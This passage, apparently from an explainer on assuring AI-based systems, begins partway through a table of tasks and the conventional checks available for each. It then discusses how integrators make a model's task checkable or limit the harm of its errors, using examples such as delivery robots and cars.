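| Recommending drug doses | Fixed limits, and a doctor | Choosing well within the limits |
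| Detecting stop signs | A map, for signs already on it | New and temporary signs |
| Detecting pedestrians | Radar or lidar, in part | Most of the task |
| Answering open-ended questions | Often only a person or another language model | Nearly everything |

The last two rows are the difficult ones. No conventional program can detect the pedestrians on a street, so developers use machine learning. With open-ended language, it may not even be clear what a correct answer is. Bloomfield and Rushby note that correctness is hard to specify as well as to check for systems that are little more than a general language model with instructions.

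An integrator can sometimes make parts of the model's task checkable. A coding assistant's program can go through conventional tests before anyone uses it, and a medical chatbot can be limited to quoting approved leaflets. An integrator can also reduce the harm a mistake would cause. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace and stops when its bumper touches something can safely use a much worse pedestrian detector than a car can. This approach doesn't work for a car that has to travel past pedestrians at 50 km/h, so its integrator still needs strong evidence that the detector works.
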